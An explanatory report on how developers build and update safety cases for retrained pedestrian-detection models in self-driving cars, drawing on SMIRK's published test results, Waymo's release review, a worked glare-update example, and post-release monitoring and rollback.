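Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, but Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build and publish one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera model classifies it as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the anomaly filter, then rejects anything too different from the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for cones and other harmless shapes.

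The operating conditions are very narrow: a rural road, at most one pedestrian, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. So the case provides no evidence about glare. It is useful because it shows every requirement beside its result. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images:

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with anomaly filter |
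|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model alone raised too many false alarms. Adding the filter fixed that but made misses within 50 metres about 18 times as common. The result still passed because the 7% limit was so loose. If a developer had added the filter in an update, a safety case based only on fixed limits would have allowed a large regression.

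The test images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Across all distances, the filter added 2,762 misses, and 92% of them were of the construction worker. The training images included no construction workers, so the filter may have treated the worker's appearance as an anomaly. It could likewise reject a pedestrian in low sun if the training images contain little glare. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the filter has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection could cause it to miss a pedestrian in every later frame.

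The limit in the last row is uncertain because the results table allows two or more misses in 3% of sequences, but the written requirement allows only 1%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets only the 3% limit, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked for the harmless shapes. Borg and colleagues caution that the simulator's scenes hardly varied, so these tests contained few of the things that cause false alarms on a real road.

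Extending the safety case to low sun would require new images and a new rating of how easily the driver can correct for a missed pedestrian. The team rated this as easy because the driver can brake, but glare may blind the driver too.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a self-driving car is ready. The company has published its own approach in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Before each release, Waymo reviews twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, collision avoidance, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the risk of severe crashes.

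Two of Waymo's twelve criteria, collision avoidance and predicted collision risk, would matter most for a glare update. For collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its software with a reference, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. For predicted collision risk, it estimates crashes per million miles from real and simulated events and compares the estimate with the rates for human drivers and its own earlier releases, which should reveal regressions. However, none of the criteria is specific to difficult light, and a regression in glare could go unnoticed in an estimate for all driving.

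At Waymo, the specialist responsible for each method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve the release. The board can approve a release but limit the mileage, introduce the software gradually, or exclude conditions such as denser fog. After release, Waymo checks whether the cars perform as well as expected when the release was approved, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

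Waymo sets its targets before each round of evaluation but does not publish the numbers. It has no formal rule for ranking the twelve criteria, so the board makes the final decision by judging them all together. This lets the board consider factors that no single number measures, but it could also make one bad result easier to explain away. If Waymo's June 2026 update for closed freeway lanes went through this review, the review approved an inadequate fix.

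### A worked case for a glare update

Suppose a robotaxi failed to detect a pedestrian in front of a low sun, and the company retrained its perception model. It wants to use the updated model in one city, on streets with limits up to 50 km/h, including in low sun. The case for release could look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company understands the cause | Sensor recordings; repeated approaches in glare and at noon | The car also misses the pedestrian at noon |
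| The repair works on unseen scenes | Paired tests on new drives and in new places; track runs in real sun | Most of the repairs come from one street |
| No serious regression appears elsewhere | Paired tests in ordinary light, by object and distance; false alarms on empty roads | New misses cluster in one group, or the test is too small |
| The planner and degradation detection suit the new outputs | Tests of the whole car; new measurements of warnings | The car brakes needlessly, or warns too late |
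| The remaining risk is acceptable in the stated operating conditions | Estimated crash rate, compared with a limit fixed in advance | The estimate depends on a figure nobody has measured |
| Monitoring and rollback are ready | Indicators with limits; a rehearsed return to a safe state | The indicators cannot reveal a miss |

The company needs to understand what caused a failure because retraining may not fix it. Retraining cannot recover a pedestrian from pixels that the sun saturated, and it does not help if the planner ignored a correct detection.

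The paired test from the previous section, with 35 repairs and 10 new misses, would support the claim about the repair. But eight of the new misses involved cyclists, so the claim about regressions fails until the company has tested more scenes with cyclists in glare and perhaps retrained the model again.

A better perception model can make the car drive worse, because the planner was built to work with the previous one. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained the same perception model twice from different random starting points. The two versions labelled the scene about equally well, scoring 0.593 and 0.586. But when they connected the second version to a planner trained with the first, the driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100. Adding a small adapter between the second version and the planner restored the score to 98.5.

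That result comes from one simulated manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic, with a planner that received the model's internal numbers rather than a list of objects. A planner that receives a list should be less sensitive, but it may still rely on the previous model's typical errors and confidence scores. Degradation detection can have the same problem. If it warns when confidence drops, and training on glare has made the model more confident, it may warn later even where the model is still wrong.

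To estimate the remaining risk, the company has to convert the model's miss rate into a crash rate. Suppose a car in glare meets an obstacle that requires braking once every 100 miles, the updated model misses 1.75% of these obstacles, and a backup (other sensors or a late detection) prevents a crash in 99% of those misses. The car would then crash about once in 571,000 miles of glare. If 2% of driving is in glare, that is one crash in about 29 million miles overall. If the backup works only 95% of the time, it is one crash in about 5.7 million miles. The result depends as much on the backup as on the model, but the company may have thousands of tests of the model and very few of the backup.

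Whether one crash in 29 million miles is acceptable depends partly on values. *Risk Management Core* (2023) treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" risk as synonyms and uses acceptance criteria to define the limit. The safety case should therefore name the criterion and the people who chose it.

### Which old evidence survives retraining?

After a change, engineers do an impact analysis to find which parts of the safety case they need to redo. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) describes how developers traditionally did this by hand and proposes software that highlights some of the effects. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues tag the argument and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. A search then shows which evidence a change has invalidated.

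Retraining can adjust millions of shared parameters at once, so developers cannot rule out unintended effects the way engineers often can when they change one function in ordinary software. A few thousand new glare images may change how the model responds to a cyclist at noon. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a safety case for perception models, sensibly allows developers to keep the claims and the test scenes but requires them to measure the miss rates again.

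| Old evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the camera's flare and dynamic range | Keep, if the camera and its settings are the same |
| Held-out scenes and their labels | Keep, if nobody has used them for training or to choose the model |
| Planner tests with a perfect list of objects | Keep, if the planner is the same |
| List of hazards | Review for new kinds of error |
| Detection rates and false alarms | Measure again, in every group |
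| Degradation detection that uses the model's confidence | Measure again |
| Tests of the whole car | Repeat, starting with the cases closest to failure |
| The previous model's safe mileage | Give it limited weight |

Repeating the tests of the whole car can take days. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) examines a set of 224 simulated tests of cruise control and lane keeping that takes 59 hours to run. Its method starts with the tests that the old software passed by the smallest margin and can skip some of the others. Across five updates, it saved up to about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8% of the tests that revealed failures.

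Saving a few hours of computing does not justify missing a fifth of those tests. The method also works only if the tests that were close to failure before the update are still the risky ones afterwards, and retraining may well change which ones are risky. It is a good way to decide which tests to run first, but it doesn't give a good reason to skip any.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a safer way to save work when updating a safety case. Its software reruns the parts of the case that a change directly affects, then reruns the parts that depend on them only if the results have changed. Retraining the perception model will change many results, so the saving will probably be small.

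### A new case, or an argument from the difference?

For each update, a developer can write a full new safety case or argue only about what changed. The shorter argument is that the previous version was acceptably safe and the updated one is no worse in any way that matters. This takes less work and focuses on regressions, which a developer can miss when writing a full case with fixed limits.

For a glare update, however, the first step is false, because the company is replacing the previous model for not being good enough in low sun. The argument can still work for ordinary light, but the company has to show separately that the new model is safe in glare. Where the new safety case does rely on the old one, any mistake in the old case carries over.

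Small losses can add up too. Suppose a company releases an update every month and its tests cannot detect a 2% rise in misses. If each update makes the model miss 2% more cyclists, it will miss 27% more after a year, even though every monthly comparison showed no regression. The company can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed older version.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends matching the evaluation effort to the change, so minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to the core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the system. It adds that a better average score is not enough to justify releasing an update. For a perception model, a reasonable policy would be to base the safety case for routine retraining on how the new model differs from the approved one, and to write a full new case when the sensors, the model's design or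 the operating conditions change.

### Can developers judge their own work?

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them want to release the product. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this motivated reasoning. Safety case authors tend to look for evidence that supports their claim, and they may accept weak evidence too readily. The paper recommends a "negative case", a deliberate search for reasons the argument could be wrong.

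The search for objections can be biased as well. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that, without a systematic process, the search depends on the reviewers' expertise and can become superficial. Some organisations search only once. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each objection, which would at least make it harder to drop an objection without answering it. For a glare update, a company could also pay a separate team to find scenes in which the updated model fails, and judge the team by how many it finds.

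Independent review helps if the reviewers can refuse approval. At Waymo, safety experts who did not develop or run the approval methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This is better than letting engineers assess their own model, but everyone Favarò and colleagues mention in this process works for Waymo or on its behalf. An outside assessor has more freedom, but if the company chooses and pays the assessor, they may hope to be hired again.

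Developers can also change the limit after seeing the result. If an updated model misses 1.75% of obstacles in glare, a limit of 2% looks sensible, and nobody can tell whether the limit would have been 1.5% if the model had done better. Setting limits in advance solves this only if someone outside the company can verify when they were set. For example, the company could file them with a regulator before the final test. The SMIRK safety case gives two different limits for the same requirement, which may be just a mistake, but readers could notice it because the whole case is public.

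Most safety cases are secret, and companies have some good reasons for this. Test scenes cost a great deal to collect, and developers could train on them if they became public. Companies also fear liability. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to sign anything that might imply responsibility, even for a system that runs only in a simulator. A company could still publish its claims, limits, results and unresolved defeaters while keeping the scenes and the model private. Outsiders could then check the argument for gaps, though they could not repeat the tests.

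### Indicators and rollback after release

The safety case makes predictions, and driving after release tests them. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt. For the glare update, they could include:

| Indicator | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Late detections per 1,000 encounters in glare | The repair works |
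| Late detections of cyclists, by light and software version | No serious regression appears elsewhere |
| Needless hard braking per 1,000 miles | The planner suits the new outputs |
| Blinding light without a warning, and warnings without blinding light | Degradation detection suits the new outputs |
| Share of miles in low sun | The operating conditions are as stated |

Reviewers need evidence beyond the model's own output to count late detections, such as lidar data or a random sample of drives, because that output omits whatever the model missed. The same is true in silent running.

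The limits should allow for chance variation. If the updated model misses 1.75% of obstacles in glare, as the tests predicted, reviewers should find about 17 or 18 misses in 1,000 encounters. A limit of 28 misses would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the true miss rate were twice that predicted, the count would reach the limit about 90% of the time.

If a company reinstalls the previous model when an indicator crosses its limit, it must also keep its cars out of low sun, because that model has the glare defect that led to the update. A robotaxi operator can impose that restriction at once, but a carmaker whose customers own the cars may have to wait for them to install the old software. In the meantime, it can only warn them or disable the feature remotely.

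When the company rolls back the updated model, it also has to reverse any changes it made to the planner and the degradation detection to suit that model. Otherwise the rollback would create an untested combination, much like the mismatched pair in Li and colleagues' experiment. Rehearsing the full rollback on a few cars before release would show whether the old parts still work together.
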